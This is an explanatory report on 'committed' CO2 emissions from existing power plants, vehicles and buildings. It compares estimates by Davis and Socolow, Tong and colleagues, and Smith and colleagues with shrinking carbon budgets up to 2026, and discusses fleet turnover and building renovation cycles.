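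These conventions can change even within one dataset. An older version of Global Energy Monitor's *Global Coal Plant Tracker methodology* assumed 40 years of operation. The July 2026 release of the *Global Coal Plant Tracker* assumes 35, except where an owner has announced a closing date. For the average coal plant in the earlier example, that change alone lowers estimated lifetime emissions from 168 to 147 million tonnes. The tracker assumes plants older than 35 will run for another five years, so a 34-year-old plant has one year left and a 36-year-old plant has five. Anyone comparing two estimates needs to check the assumed lifetimes first, because the estimates may differ even if the plants haven't changed.

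Committed emissions can depend as much on how much plants run as on how long they last. Tong and colleagues found that adding five years to the lifetimes of existing power plants and factories raised committed emissions by roughly 70–100 Gt. Raising their capacity factor by nine percentage points, for example from 46% to 55%, had about the same effect. Davis and Socolow's published range of 192–439 Gt reflects lifetimes of 30 to 50 years but doesn't include errors in how much plants run or emit.

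### Filling the gaps in the data

No single source contained all four facts about every plant, so Davis and Socolow combined databases. They took opening and closing years from a commercial database of generators, and emissions from Carbon Monitoring for Action (CARMA), a public database run by the Center for Global Development. CARMA reports emissions by plant, and a plant often contains several generators, so Davis and Socolow divided each plant's emissions among its generators in proportion to capacity.

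The commercial database gave opening years for 83% of the generators. For another 13%, Davis and Socolow used the average opening year of generators in the same country that burned the same fuel and differed in size by no more than 75 megawatts. The remaining 4% had not yet opened. The database lacked closing years for about half of the 13,026 retired generators. Davis and Socolow first assumed that these had closed at the age of 40. This put the closing dates of about two-thirds of them after 2012, which was impossible, so they estimated those dates from similar generators. Mistakes about closed plants affect the historical record but not the 307 Gt, because a closed plant has no remaining commitment.

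Errors in the emissions data do affect the 307 Gt estimate. Ummel (2012), who managed CARMA at the time, explains in *CARMA Revisited* that only about 10% of the world's CO2-emitting power plants regularly disclosed their emissions. These plants tended to be large, and produced about 35% of the CO2 from electricity. Ummel estimated the other plants' emissions with statistical models of American plants, which use features such as a plant's size, age and technology to predict how much it runs and how efficiently it burns fuel. He then adjusted the predictions to fit national totals.

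Ummel estimated that CARMA's figure for a plant's annual CO2 was within 20% of the true value in 75% of cases. The share was only 45% for annual electricity generation, because a plant's output depends on prices, rules and repairs that outsiders cannot easily observe. Since each country's figures have to fit a national total, an overestimate for one plant tends to go with an underestimate for another. The database is therefore more reliable for a country or the world than for a single plant. But Ummel had no disclosed emissions from Chinese plants, and China accounted for 42% of the remaining commitments in Davis and Socolow's results. A large part of their estimate thus depends on how well data from American plants can be used to predict emissions from Chinese ones.

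Researchers have even less data outside the power sector. Tong and colleagues estimated the number of vehicles on the road from decades of sales figures and records of how quickly Americans and Chinese scrap their vehicles. For factories in most countries, they started with national emissions and assumed that factories were about as old as local power plants. They could check this only in China, where records of individual cement kilns and blast furnaces showed similar ages. They made the same assumption about equipment in homes, shops and farms, but had no such records to check it against, and they describe this as the least supported part of their method. This equipment commits 29 Gt if it lasts 20 years, 74 Gt if it lasts 40 and 135 Gt if it lasts 60.

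### Plants that run less as they age

Davis and Socolow assume that a plant emits the same amount every year of its life. For most plants, they use emissions from 2009. They acknowledge that constant emissions are unrealistic, because plants usually run less as they become less efficient and less competitive.

The resulting error depends on a plant's age. An old plant that ran only occasionally in 2009 probably ran much more when it was new, so the method understates its past emissions. Davis and Socolow compared their reconstructed annual totals with International Energy Agency figures. The two were within 9% of each other after 1985 but differed by up to 42% before 1975.

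For a young plant, the same assumption overstates future emissions. Suppose a coal plant has a capacity factor of 60% for its first 20 years and 28% for the next 20. Its lifetime average is 44%, so an estimate made in its fifth year that assumes 60% throughout will overstate its lifetime emissions by more than a third. Young plants account for much of the remaining commitment, so this assumption is more likely to make the estimates too high than too low.

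A related problem is that the formula treats every plant separately. *New coal plants hit ‘10-year’ global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that China's coal capacity grew by 6% in 2025 while its coal-fired generation fell by 1.2%. In India, capacity grew by 3.8% and generation fell by 2.9%. New coal plants were competing for the same customers with old ones and with record amounts of wind and solar power. Adding 167 million tonnes for each new gigawatt of coal, without lowering the capacity factors of the existing plants, therefore counts some of the same electricity twice.

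Global Energy Monitor reduces this problem by recalculating each country's average capacity factor from recent generation data. That corrects the starting point, but the estimate of lifetime emissions still assumes that plants will run at current rates for decades. If wind and solar power continue to take sales from coal, Global Energy Monitor will have to lower the estimate again in its next update.

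### Emissions outside the formula

The formula counts only the CO2 from a plant's chimney. It leaves out emissions from the energy used to mine, process and transport the fuel, as do Tong and colleagues. Counting only chimney CO2 understates the warming from gas plants, because natural gas is mostly methane, a much more powerful greenhouse gas than CO2, and some of it leaks from wells and pipelines before it reaches the plant. Leakage varies with the extraction method, the age of the equipment and the strictness of regulation, so two identical gas plants can cause different amounts of warming if their fuel comes from different places.

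Global Energy Monitor's *Estimating carbon dioxide emissions from gas plants* uses a lifecycle figure for gas, which normally includes emissions from producing and delivering the fuel. Its formula for coal covers only combustion. Comparing the two results directly therefore makes gas look worse relative to coal than a like-for-like comparison would.

Commitment accounts also omit enabling infrastructure, such as roads and gas pipelines. Davis and Socolow suggest that researchers could include it, but consider this conceptually harder. For example, a pipeline that supplies ten power plants helps keep all ten in use. Assigning the plants' emissions to the pipeline as well would count the same CO2 twice, but assigning it none would leave out its effect on whether the owners build an eleventh plant.

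The same accounting can cover fuel that is still underground. On this view, a company that pays to find an oil field intends to sell the oil, so new reserves are commitments and extraction turns them into emissions. Between 1980 and 2013, companies extracted about 120 Gt of oil, or about 370 Gt of CO2. But they added more than twice that much oil to their proven reserves, the deposits they could profitably extract. Reserves therefore grew by 137 Gt, which raised the commitment from oil by about 420 Gt of CO2.

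A fuel reserve is a much weaker commitment than a power plant, because someone still has to build and run the machines that burn the fuel. Proven coal reserves in 2013 would release about 1,700 Gt of CO2 if burned, roughly eight times as much as Davis and Socolow expected from all existing coal-fired power plants. Adding reserves to the commitments of power plants would also count some emissions twice, because the plants will burn some of that coal.

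Another weakness is that committed emissions don't reliably predict the effect of a policy. Tong and colleagues isolate the emissions of existing equipment by assuming that nobody builds more fossil-fuel devices and that the old ones close on schedule. They say this scenario is not meant to be realistic. One reason is that a ban on new plants would give owners an incentive to keep old ones running longer.

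In the earlier invented example, an existing coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and a cleaner replacement costs $45. Suppose the coal plant needs an overhaul that raises its cost by $20, to $50. The owner would normally close it. But if the government bans new fossil-fuel plants before anyone has built enough clean ones, electricity becomes scarce and its price might rise to $60. The owner will then pay for the overhaul and keep burning coal. If every plant operating in 2012 had its life extended from 40 to 50 years in this way, the remaining commitment would grow by about 132 Gt, almost as much as seven years of new construction at the 2012 rate would add. That is an extreme case, but even a modest extension could cancel part of the benefit of a ban.

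## How much CO2 is already committed, and does it break the carbon budgets?

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) made the first worldwide estimate of committed emissions in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*. They calculated that the fossil-fuel devices then in use would release 496 Gt of CO2 between 2010 and 2060 if nobody built any more. Their low and high scenarios gave 282 and 701 Gt. In the central case, warming would reach 1.3 °C above pre-industrial levels and atmospheric CO2 would stay below 430 parts per million. They thought this would probably avoid many of the main effects of climate change, and concluded that the sources of the most threatening emissions had yet to be built.

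People kept building after 2010. Tong and colleagues estimated that the equipment in use in 2018 would emit another 658 Gt of CO2, even though the equipment from 2010 had by then released eight years' worth of its emissions. Power plants planned or under construction would add 188 Gt if they all opened, bringing the total to 846 Gt. The Global Carbon Project expects the CO2 concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, nearly the level the 2010 estimate allowed for, with decades of committed emissions still to come.

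Tong and colleagues give a range of 226 to 1,479 Gt for existing equipment and 37 to 427 Gt for the proposed plants. The ranges reflect different assumptions, not statistical error. The low figure for existing equipment assumes that every power plant and factory lasts 20 years and runs at 20% of capacity, and the high figure assumes 60 years and 80%. Tong and colleagues doubt that owners could recover their investment at the low end. The high end is also hard to believe, because plants running at 80% of capacity instead of the historical 53% would need buyers for about 50% more output. The central estimate uses the 40-year lifetime described earlier and historical running rates.

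### Where the 658 Gt would come from

| Sector | Committed emissions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (including heating plants and refineries) | 358 Gt | 54% |
| Industry | 162 Gt | 25% |
| Transport | 64 Gt | 10% |
| Homes | 42 Gt | 6% |
| Commercial buildings | 18 Gt | 3% |
| Other, such as farm machinery and fishing boats | 14 Gt | 2% |

Electricity accounts for a larger share of committed emissions than of annual ones (54% against 46% in 2018) because power plants last a long time. The effect of lifetimes is clearer for factories and road vehicles, which emit almost the same amount each year (6.2 and 5.9 Gt). At the 2018 rate, factories had about 26 years of emissions ahead of them and road vehicles had less than 11, because vehicles last only about a third as long.

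The weakly supported estimates for buildings and farm equipment have little effect on the total. Assuming the equipment lasts 20 or 60 years instead of 40 changes the total by less than 10%.

China's equipment accounts for 270 Gt, or 41% of the total. The United States and India have 57 Gt each, and the 28 countries then in the European Union have 49 Gt. Age explains much of the gap between China and the richer economies. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and 12 in India, compared with 33 in the European Union and almost 40 in the United States. Assuming a 40-year lifetime, the average Chinese plant had 29 years left and the average American plant had less than one.

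The 188 Gt from proposed plants comes from 579 GW of coal capacity, 583 GW of gas and 40 GW of oil. Coal accounts for 97 Gt and the other fuels for 91 Gt. The coal figure matches the earlier rule of thumb that 6 GW of new coal capacity commits the world to about 1 Gt. The rule of thumb for gas, 12 GW per gigatonne, would give only about 49 Gt for the gas plants, so Tong and colleagues probably expected new gas plants to run more than those Davis and Socolow studied.

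Estimates for proposed plants can go out of date quickly. Two earlier studies, using 2016 data, put the committed emissions of proposed coal plants at about 150 and 210 Gt. Two years later, Tong and colleagues found only about 100 Gt, because developers had cancelled so many projects. Cancelling a proposed plant costs far less than closing a working one, so the 188 Gt is much less firmly committed than the 658 Gt.

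### Two answers in the same year

Tong and colleagues compared their total with the carbon budgets in a 2018 special report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Counting from the start of 2018, the budget was 580 Gt for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C and 420 Gt for a 66% chance. Emissions from existing equipment alone would exceed both. To stay within the 1.5 °C budgets, power plants and factories would have to last less than 25 years or run at less than 30% of capacity. The budgets for 2 °C were 1,170 to 1,500 Gt, so even the total with proposed plants would fit within them.

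They also estimated that if nobody built any more fossil-fuel equipment, emissions would fall by about 10% a year as existing equipment closed. That would be slower than the 13% or so a year needed to limit warming to 1.5 °C, but twice as fast as the 5% needed for 2 °C.

A few months earlier, Smith, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*, had reached the opposite conclusion about the 1.5°C limit. In their scenario, starting at the end of 2018, owners replace every fossil-fuel device with a zero-carbon one at the end of its normal life. Emissions then fall almost linearly, by about 0.84 Gt a year, and come close to zero after 40 years.

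Smith and colleagues fed this decline into FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates temperatures from emissions. The exact strength of the climate's response is uncertain, so they ran the model with 1,000 different sets of assumptions and kept the 310 runs that reproduced the warming observed so far. Warming peaked below 1.5 °C in 64% of those runs.

Surprisingly, Smith and colleagues started with more committed CO2 than Tong and colleagues. Their phase-out releases 195 billion tonnes of carbon, or 715 Gt of CO2 (a tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2), compared with Tong's 658 Gt. When they assumed that power plants would last 50 years, the total rose to about 909 Gt, and still fewer than half the runs went above 1.5 °C. So in their model the world could emit more than 900 Gt with an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, whereas the IPCC's figure was 580 Gt.

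### Which assumptions made the difference

The two teams treated retirement in much the same way, assuming that power plants run for 40 years and that no new fossil-fuel plants are built. Tong and colleagues' newer data showed a younger fleet of power plants, but this raised their estimate for electricity by only 13 Gt.

They differed more over greenhouse gases other than CO2. Smith and colleagues assumed that emissions of these gases would decline too. Part of the decline follows from closing fossil-fuel equipment, since gas wells and coal mines release methane, but their scenario also cuts emissions from farming. Livestock emissions end within three years because farmers slaughter all their meat animals and do not replace them. Emissions from rice fields and fertiliser fall to zero by 2100, and deforestation stops immediately. In the scenarios behind the IPCC's budgets, emissions of the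 other gases fall but do not reach zero this century.

These assumptions matter because the CO2 budget depends on how much warming the other gases cause. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO2, each 0.1 °C less warming from other gases adds about 220 Gt to the budget. Smith and colleagues tested several alternative assumptions about farming, which changed the temperature in 2100 by between −0.08 and +0.12 °C. The upper figure is equivalent to about 270 Gt of CO2. Tong's total exceeded the IPCC's even-chance budget by only 78 Gt, or less than 0.04 °C of warming.

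The teams also used different estimates of how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes. According to Tong and colleagues, FaIR's estimate is lower than the one the IPCC used to set its budgets, and would have made those budgets considerably larger. The IPCC said that uncertainty about how the climate responds to CO2 and other gases could lower the 1.5 °C budget by 400 Gt or raise it by 200 Gt.

Particles add to the uncertainty. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur and other pollutants that form a haze of particles, which reflects some sunlight and cools the planet. These particles wash out of the air within weeks, so closing a coal plant soon removes their cooling effect, while the CO2 stays. Nobody knows precisely how strong this cooling is, but the stronger it is, the more warming its loss will cause. Smith and colleagues found that if the cooling is weak, the phase-out keeps warming below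 1.5 °C in every run.

Both calculations leave out some possible effects. A University of Leeds press release about the study, *Avoiding fossil fuel 'lock-in' could limit global temperature rise* (2019), says that the results depend on the climate not crossing any large tipping points in the coming decades, such as extensive permafrost thaw. The budgets that Tong and colleagues used also exclude such feedbacks, which the IPCC thought could reduce those budgets by about 100 Gt this century.

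A similar disagreement arose earlier over electricity alone. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2018) concluded that existing power plants, with about 300 Gt of committed emissions, were enough to take the world past 1.5 °C. But 300 Gt is about half of a 580 Gt budget. Smith and colleagues object that the conclusion depends on giving power plants a fixed share of the budget and ignores how quickly other sectors or emissions of other gases could change. Their objection is fair, because there is no scientific way to decide how much of the budget belongs to electricity and how much to cars or steel. Counting emissions across the whole economy avoids this problem for energy, but we still have to set aside part of the budget for land use and farming.

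Both 2019 conclusions can therefore be correct. Smith and colleagues showed that the machines in use in 2018 did not by themselves make 1.5 °C impossible, while Tong and colleagues found that those machines would exceed the limit unless the IPCC's budgets were substantially wrong or other emissions fell much further than expected. The Tong study is the better guide for planning, since no government was proposing to eliminate the world's livestock within three years. But its margin for 1.5 °C was narrow enough that a modest revision of the budget could have reversed the conclusion.

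### The IPCC's view

The IPCC compared committed emissions with its temperature limits again in its 2022 assessment, using a slightly different measure. A figure in the report compares the future emissions of existing and planned infrastructure with the total net CO2 that the world emits before reaching net zero in computer scenarios that meet each limit. Net emissions are CO2 released minus CO2 removed from the air, so a scenario that removes 100 Gt by planting forests, for example, has room for 100 Gt more from power plants and factories.

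DrillOrDrop's *Scientists warn current fossil fuel emissions will breach 1.5C warming limit* (2023) quotes the panel's blunter 2023 summary, which found that emissions from existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining budget for 1.5 °C "without additional abatement", meaning further steps to cut those emissions, such as capturing the CO2 or closing plants early. If planned infrastructure is included and plants run as they have in the past, the total roughly equals the budget for 2 °C. This agrees with Tong and colleagues on 1.5 °C but leaves less room under 2 °C than they found. The IPCC reviews other researchers' work and does not keep its own list of machines, so its figures are not a separate count.

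### The comparison in 2026

The phase-out that Smith and colleagues imagined did not begin. If it had, annual fossil fuel emissions would be nearly 7 Gt lower in 2026 than in 2018. Instead, they reached a record in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Deforestation did not stop either. Carbon Brief estimates that land use emitted an average of 4.9 Gt a year between 2016 and 2025, and expects these emissions to rise in 2026, mainly because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia.

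Smith and colleagues also tested a later start. If the phase-out began in 2030, more than half of the runs exceeded 1.5 °C, even when power plants closed ten years early. The delay added about 0.25 °C of warming in a typical run, though more than two-thirds of the runs still stayed below 2 °C. The 64% chance no longer applies because it depended on the world starting to replace its equipment in 2018.

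The carbon budget for 1.5 °C has shrunk. *The atlas of unburnable oil for supply-side climate policies* gives it as 500 Gt of CO2 from 2020 for an even chance of staying within that limit. *Global fossil fuel reduction pathways under different climate mitigation strategies and ambitions* reports that a newer estimate had halved it to 250 Gt by 2023. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts it at 170 Gt, and the 2026 edition lowered it to the 150 Gt mentioned earlier.

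Emissions explain only part of these changes. At about 42 Gt a year, the world emitted some 126 Gt between the start of 2020 and the start of 2023, half of the fall from 500 to 250 Gt. Revised estimates must account for most of the rest. More recent revisions have raised the budget. Emissions of 43.3 Gt in 2026 should have reduced a budget of 170 Gt to about 127 Gt, but the new estimate is 150 Gt. Even so, Climate Change Tracker expects the budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C to run out during 2026.

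Tong and colleagues' 658 Gt covers the equipment that existed in 2018. A simple calculation suggests that at least about 390 Gt of it remained at the start of 2026. Fossil-fuel emissions were about 38.4 Gt in the record year of 2025 and lower in each of the six years before it, so they totaled less than 270 Gt over the seven years. Subtracting all of that from 658 Gt leaves about 390 Gt. This is a minimum because some of the emissions came from newer plants and vehicles, which also have committed emissions of their own.

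In a higher case, new construction would have committed the world to as much CO2 as all equipment released in those years, so the total would still be 658 Gt. The table compares both cases with Friedlingstein and colleagues' budgets for a 50% chance of staying below three temperature limits.

| Limit | Remaining budget | If 390 Gt is committed | If 658 Gt is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 170 Gt | 2.3 times the budget | 3.9 times the budget |
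| 1.7 °C | 525 Gt | 74% of the budget | 125% of the budget |
| 2 °C | 1,055 Gt | 37% of the budget | 62% of the budget |

In 2019, whether committed emissions exceeded the 1.5 °C budget depended on livestock and on the details of a climate model. By 2026, the excess was too large for such details to change the answer. It is 220 Gt even in the lower case, and would be slightly larger with the newer budget figure of 150 Gt. The 2 °C budget still has room for the emissions from all existing equipment in both cases. Whether the 1.7 °C budget does depends on how much people have built since 2018.

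Interpolating between the budgets in the table gives a rough estimate of the warming if existing equipment keeps running: about 1.6 °C for 390 Gt and a little under 1.8 °C for 658 Gt. Clearing forests at the recent rate for another 20 years would add about 100 Gt. Both cases assume that plants run as they did before 2018. Coal plants in China and India have recently run less, and lower running rates would reduce the total.

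Closing equipment on schedule is now far too slow to meet the 1.5 °C limit. If total emissions fell in a straight line from 43.3 Gt a year to zero, they would average half of 43.3 Gt a year during the decline. Staying within a budget of 150 Gt would therefore require reaching zero in about seven years, when a power plant that opened in 2018 would be only 15 years old. The United Nations said in September 2026 that the world would miss the 1.5 °C target within years, according to Gulf News, and scientists have turned to limiting how far temperatures rise above it and for how long.

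### Counting the fuel in mines and oil fields

Researchers can also estimate committed emissions from fuel reserves. Trout and colleagues (2022) estimated how much CO2 would come from "developed reserves", the oil, gas and coal in fields and mines where companies have discovered the fuel, committed to extracting it and received regulatory approval. This category is much narrower than the proven reserves discussed earlier, which can include deposits that nobody has yet decided to extract. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* gives their total as 936 Gt of CO2, including 446 Gt from coal.

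Developed reserves are a small part of the fossil fuel underground. *The atlas of unburnable oil* puts the CO2 in all the world's fossil-fuel resources at nearly 11,000 Gt, more than ten times the amount in developed reserves. Fuel will not run out in time to keep emissions within any of the budgets.

As with proven reserves, adding the 936 Gt to the 658 Gt from devices would count much of the same CO2 twice. Suppose a coal mine supplies only one power plant. Burning all the mine's coal would release 100 million tonnes of CO2. The plant will emit 168 million tonnes over the rest of its life, 100 million from the mine's coal and 68 million from coal bought elsewhere. Adding the mine's total to the plant's gives 268 million tonnes, which counts the mine's 100 million twice.

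Emissions for which both the fuel supply and the machine already exist can be no more than 658 Gt, the smaller of the two worldwide totals. The amount could be lower because the fuels may not match; for example, surplus coal in developed mines can't fuel petrol cars.

The larger total for fuel means oil, gas and mining companies have committed themselves to extracting more than existing devices are likely to burn. If the equipment in use in 2018 runs for its expected life, developed reserves will still hold fuel that would emit about 280 Gt of CO2 when burned. The owners of those reserves can sell all their fuel only if people keep plants and vehicles running for longer or buy new ones, so they have a financial interest in both.

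The count of fuel can inform decisions that a count of devices cannot, such as whether to approve a coal mine. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* concerns a mine proposed in Cumbria, in north-west England. A mine burns little of its own coal, so it would hardly appear in a count of devices. But developed reserves already hold almost twice the 500 Gt of CO2 that the IPCC allowed for 1.5 °C from 2020. The world cannot burn them all without exceeding that limit, and a new mine would add to them. Supporters of a mine can reply that its coal would replace coal from somewhere else. That depends on how other producers respond to the extra supply, which neither count measures.

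The same uncertainty affects plant closures. When an owner closes a coal plant early, the coal it would have burned stays in the developed reserves, and the mine may sell it at a lower price to another plant that was running below capacity. Closing the plant then saves less CO2 than a count of devices suggests, unless the mine also cuts its output.

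## How long do vehicles, buildings and city layouts keep emissions going?

Vehicles wear out much sooner than power plants, yet petrol cars have dominated American roads for about a century. How long vehicles keep emissions going depends on how fast owners replace them and what they buy instead.

### How a fleet changes

Fleet turnover is the gradual replacement of old vehicles by new ones. The number of vehicles at the end of a year is the number a year earlier, plus sales, minus scrapped vehicles. *Decarbonization potential of electrifying 50% of U.S. light-duty vehicle sales by 2030* calculates this separately for electric and other vehicles, and for cars and trucks, in every U.S. state.

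In a hypothetical country with 15 million petrol cars, each car lasts exactly 15 years and the cars' ages are evenly spread, so owners scrap and replace 1 million a year. If every new car is electric from now on, the petrol fleet shrinks by 1 million cars a year and disappears after 15 years. In a slower scenario, the electric share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over 15 years.

| Year | Electric share of the fleet if all sales switch at once | Electric share of sales in the slower version | Electric share of the fleet in the slower version |
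|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% | 22% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the slower version, half the fleet still burns petrol in the year dealers sell their last petrol car, because the fleet consists of cars sold over the past 15 years and electric cars averaged 50% of sales in that period. The last petrol cars leave the road in year 30.

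National Geographic (2019) gives the example of a car that emits four tons of CO2 a year for 15 years, or 60 tons over its lifetime. A fleet of 15 million such cars emits 60 million tons a year. If the cars have 7.5 years left on average, they would emit another 450 million tons even if all new cars sold from now on were electric. A slower switch to electric sales would release 900 million tons in total, half of it from cars built after the switch began. Starting that slower switch a year later would add another 60 million tons.

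### Sales and cars on the road

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports the same lag in real fleets. The figures below come from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

| | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Electric share of all cars on the road |
|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | about 5% |
| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than one-third |

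Almost all new cars sold in Norway are electric, but most cars on its roads still burn petrol or diesel. The electric share of its fleet is below the 50% in the example, possibly because sales rose faster, leaving less time for old cars to wear out. If the rise in the example took 10 years instead of 15, the fleet would be one-third electric at the end of it. Longer car lifetimes also lower the share, to 37.5% with a 20-year life and a 15-year rise in sales.

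The IEA counts plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, as electric cars. Cars that run only on batteries made up 65% of electric car sales in 2025, or about 16% of all new cars. Some of the others will keep burning petrol for as long as they last.

Car sales are still moving towards electric models. In *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets*, the IEA expects electric cars to make up 29% of cars sold worldwide in 2026. In its longer-term scenarios, that share reaches around 50% in 2035, with as many as 510 million electric vehicles on the road, even without new policies. But under current or announced policies, the IEA expects only about 22% to just over 25% of all vehicles on the road, including motorcycles and three-wheelers, to be electric that year.

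The world's fleet is also growing, whereas the invented one stays the same size. S&P Global Mobility's *Discover 2026 automotive aftermarket industry trends* (2026) forecasts that the number of light vehicles will rise from 1.6 billion in 2025 to 1.9 billion in 2034. Combined with the IEA's figure of 510 million electric vehicles, this gives a rough estimate that the number of non-electric vehicles would fall from about 1.5 billion to just under 1.4 billion, or by less than 10% in a decade. Many of the electric cars would add to the fleet because their buyers had no car before.

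### Are people keeping cars longer?

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews assumed in their 2010 estimate that American cars last 17 years and heavy vehicles 28. Tong and colleagues assumed about 15 years for cars and other light vehicles, with some regional variation in fuel economy and distance driven, according to UC Irvine's *‘Committed’ CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds*. Two more years of use would raise the committed emissions of National Geographic's car from 60 to 68 tons.

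Recent figures suggest that 15 years is too short a lifetime to assume for cars in several rich countries. If cars lasted exactly 15 years and their ages were evenly spread, their average age would be 7.5 years. SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* reports US government data in which the average age of passenger cars rose from 8.9 years in 2000 to 14.5 in 2025, and that of light trucks, which include pickups, rose from 8.4 to 11.9. British cars averaged seven years and five months in 2015 and nine years and ten months in 2025. For American cars and light trucks together, the Auto Care Association's latest figure is a record 12.9 years, according to Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years*.

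Average age is an imperfect guide to lifetime, because it also rises when people buy fewer new cars. American buyers have shifted from ordinary cars to light trucks, which raises the average age of cars even if no car lasts longer. The scrapping rate is better evidence. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million light vehicles in the United States and a scrapping rate of 4.5% a year. At that rate, or 13 million vehicles a year, it would take about 22 years to scrap a fleet of that size. If vehicles lasted 15 years and the fleet stayed the same size, owners would scrap 6.7% a year.

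The average Dutch car was scrapped at about 15 years old around 2003 and is now scrapped at 20, according to Autoblog's *Harde cijfers bewijzen*, which draws on Dutch motor trade statistics. Autoblog attributes the rise to the price of new cars, including taxes and the cost of electric models. S&P Global Mobility expects the average age of cars on the road in Europe to pass 14 years in 2026 and reach 16 by 2034. It gives similar reasons, and adds that older cars are reliable and cheap to maintain and that some buyers are unsure about battery cars. A change meant to remove petrol cars can therefore lead some owners to keep theirs a little longer, just as a ban on new power plants might keep old ones running longer.

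If cars lasted 20 years instead of 15 and people drove them as much each year, the remaining committed emissions of a fleet spread evenly across ages would rise by a third. But cars may last longer partly because people drive them less. *The closing longevity gap between battery electric vehicles and internal combustion vehicles* describes research for Britain's transport department that assumed every vehicle would cover 200,000 km in 14 years. A car that took 20 years to cover that distance would emit roughly the same CO2 over its life, so the extra years would matter mainly because they delay the next purchase.

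A car that leaves one country's roads may also continue to be driven in another. *Real-world mileage and survival of electric vehicles in Britain* uses roadworthiness test records to track how many of the vehicles registered in a given year remain as they age, but a car missing from such records may have been exported rather than scrapped. Poland imported 855,587 used cars in 2025, more than the number of new cars it added, and they were 12.5 years old on average, according to Interia's *Auta w Polsce są coraz starsze. Padł kolejny rekord*. The average car on Polish roads was 16.2 years old, older than the 15-year life that Tong and colleagues assumed. Data from one country can't disprove a worldwide assumption, but a government that assumes a car's emissions end when it leaves the national fleet will overstate its contribution to cutting emissions. Held, Rosat and colleagues (2021), in *Lifespans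 of passenger cars in Europe*, note that electrification can cut emissions only as quickly as new vehicles replace old ones.

### Replacing a petrol car with another

Suppose drivers in the invented country replace every scrapped car with another petrol car. The fleet's committed emissions will stay at 450 million tons, because each year's new cars add as much in future emissions as the fleet releases that year. After 45 years the fleet will have released 2,700 million tons, six times the initial commitment, even though no car will have lasted longer than expected.

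Davis, Caldeira and Matthews acknowledged in 2010 that their count left out the infrastructure that leads people to replace devices with similar ones. For example, an electric car may require a home charger, which someone renting a flat may not be able to install. Seto and colleagues suggest measuring how much filling stations, refineries and pipelines contribute to lock-in by their estimated replacement cost per unit of fuel burned. A high replacement cost would show that the equipment is valuable, but not how many drivers would switch without it.

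Governments sometimes pay people to replace one conventional car with another. Since 2024 China has offered 20,000 yuan to people who trade in an older vehicle for a new electric car, and 15,000 yuan to those who choose a new conventional one. The IEA reports 11.5 million applications in 2025, of which nearly 60% were for electric and similar vehicles. That leaves more than 4 million for conventional cars, which might run until about 2040. They probably burn less fuel than the cars they replaced, but each purchase delays the owner's next chance to switch to an electric car.

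Car buyers in other countries have responded quickly to price. Türkiye charged a 10% registration tax on battery cars and 45–80% on other cars, and the electric share of sales rose from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025. New Zealand ended its discount for clean cars, and electric sales fell by 70% in 2024. The existing infrastructure made petrol cars the easier choice at a given price, but it did not force people to buy them. Neither country had time to rebuild its road network or suburbs, so a large enough change in price could outweigh that advantage without new infrastructure.

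### Boilers, walls and windows

A house contains parts that owners replace at very different rates. Seto and colleagues arrange them roughly like this:

| How long they last | Parts of a building or its surroundings | Effect on energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | Site, orientation, shade from nearby objects | How much sun and wind reach the building |
| Long | Walls, basements, district heating and gas networks | How easily heat escapes, and which fuels are available |
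| Shorter | Insulation, windows, doors, roofs | How much heating the rooms need |
| Shortest | Boilers, air conditioners, lamps | How much fuel or electricity it takes to provide heat, cooling and light |

The boiler is the only item in the table that burns fuel, so it is the only one that a count of devices is sure to include. The estimates for it are weak. In 2010, Davis, Caldeira and Matthews had few data on equipment in buildings, so they used the lifetimes of power plants instead. If boilers are among the shortest-lived parts of a building, as Seto and colleagues say, Tong and colleagues' estimate based on a 20-year life may be more accurate than their estimate based on 40 years. But the owner of a house with a gas connection and draughty walls may well buy another gas boiler, and neither estimate includes the new boiler's emissions.

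The building itself can last far longer. Typical lifetimes range from 20–30 years in places like China to more than 100 in Australia and New Zealand. Durable materials explain part of the difference, but Seto and colleagues also mention wealth, migration and whether people value old buildings. If the number of buildings stays constant and their ages are evenly spread, builders replace 4% of them a year when buildings last 25 years and 1% when they last 100. Faster replacement gives a country more opportunities to build well but uses more cement and steel.

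Where buildings last a century, most emissions savings have to come from renovation. Seto and colleagues estimate that major retrofits happen about every 20 years in the United States, where people regularly remodel, and every 40 years in Europe, where owners tend to replace parts of the building's shell only when necessary. About 5% of American buildings and 2.5% of European ones would therefore undergo major work each year. If a European house is renovated today without added insulation, its next major retrofit might not happen until the 2060s.

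The quality of the work matters for the same reason. In an invented example, the gas boiler in an old house emits 3 tonnes of CO2 a year. A light (or "shallow") renovation cuts this by 30%, to 2.1 tonnes, and a thorough one cuts it by 80%, to 0.6 tonnes. The house therefore emits 1.5 tonnes a year more after the light renovation than after the thorough one, or 60 tonnes more over a 40-year cycle and 30 tonnes more over a 20-year one. The owner could order the thorough renovation a few years later, but would then pay for labour and scaffolding twice and throw away nearly new windows.

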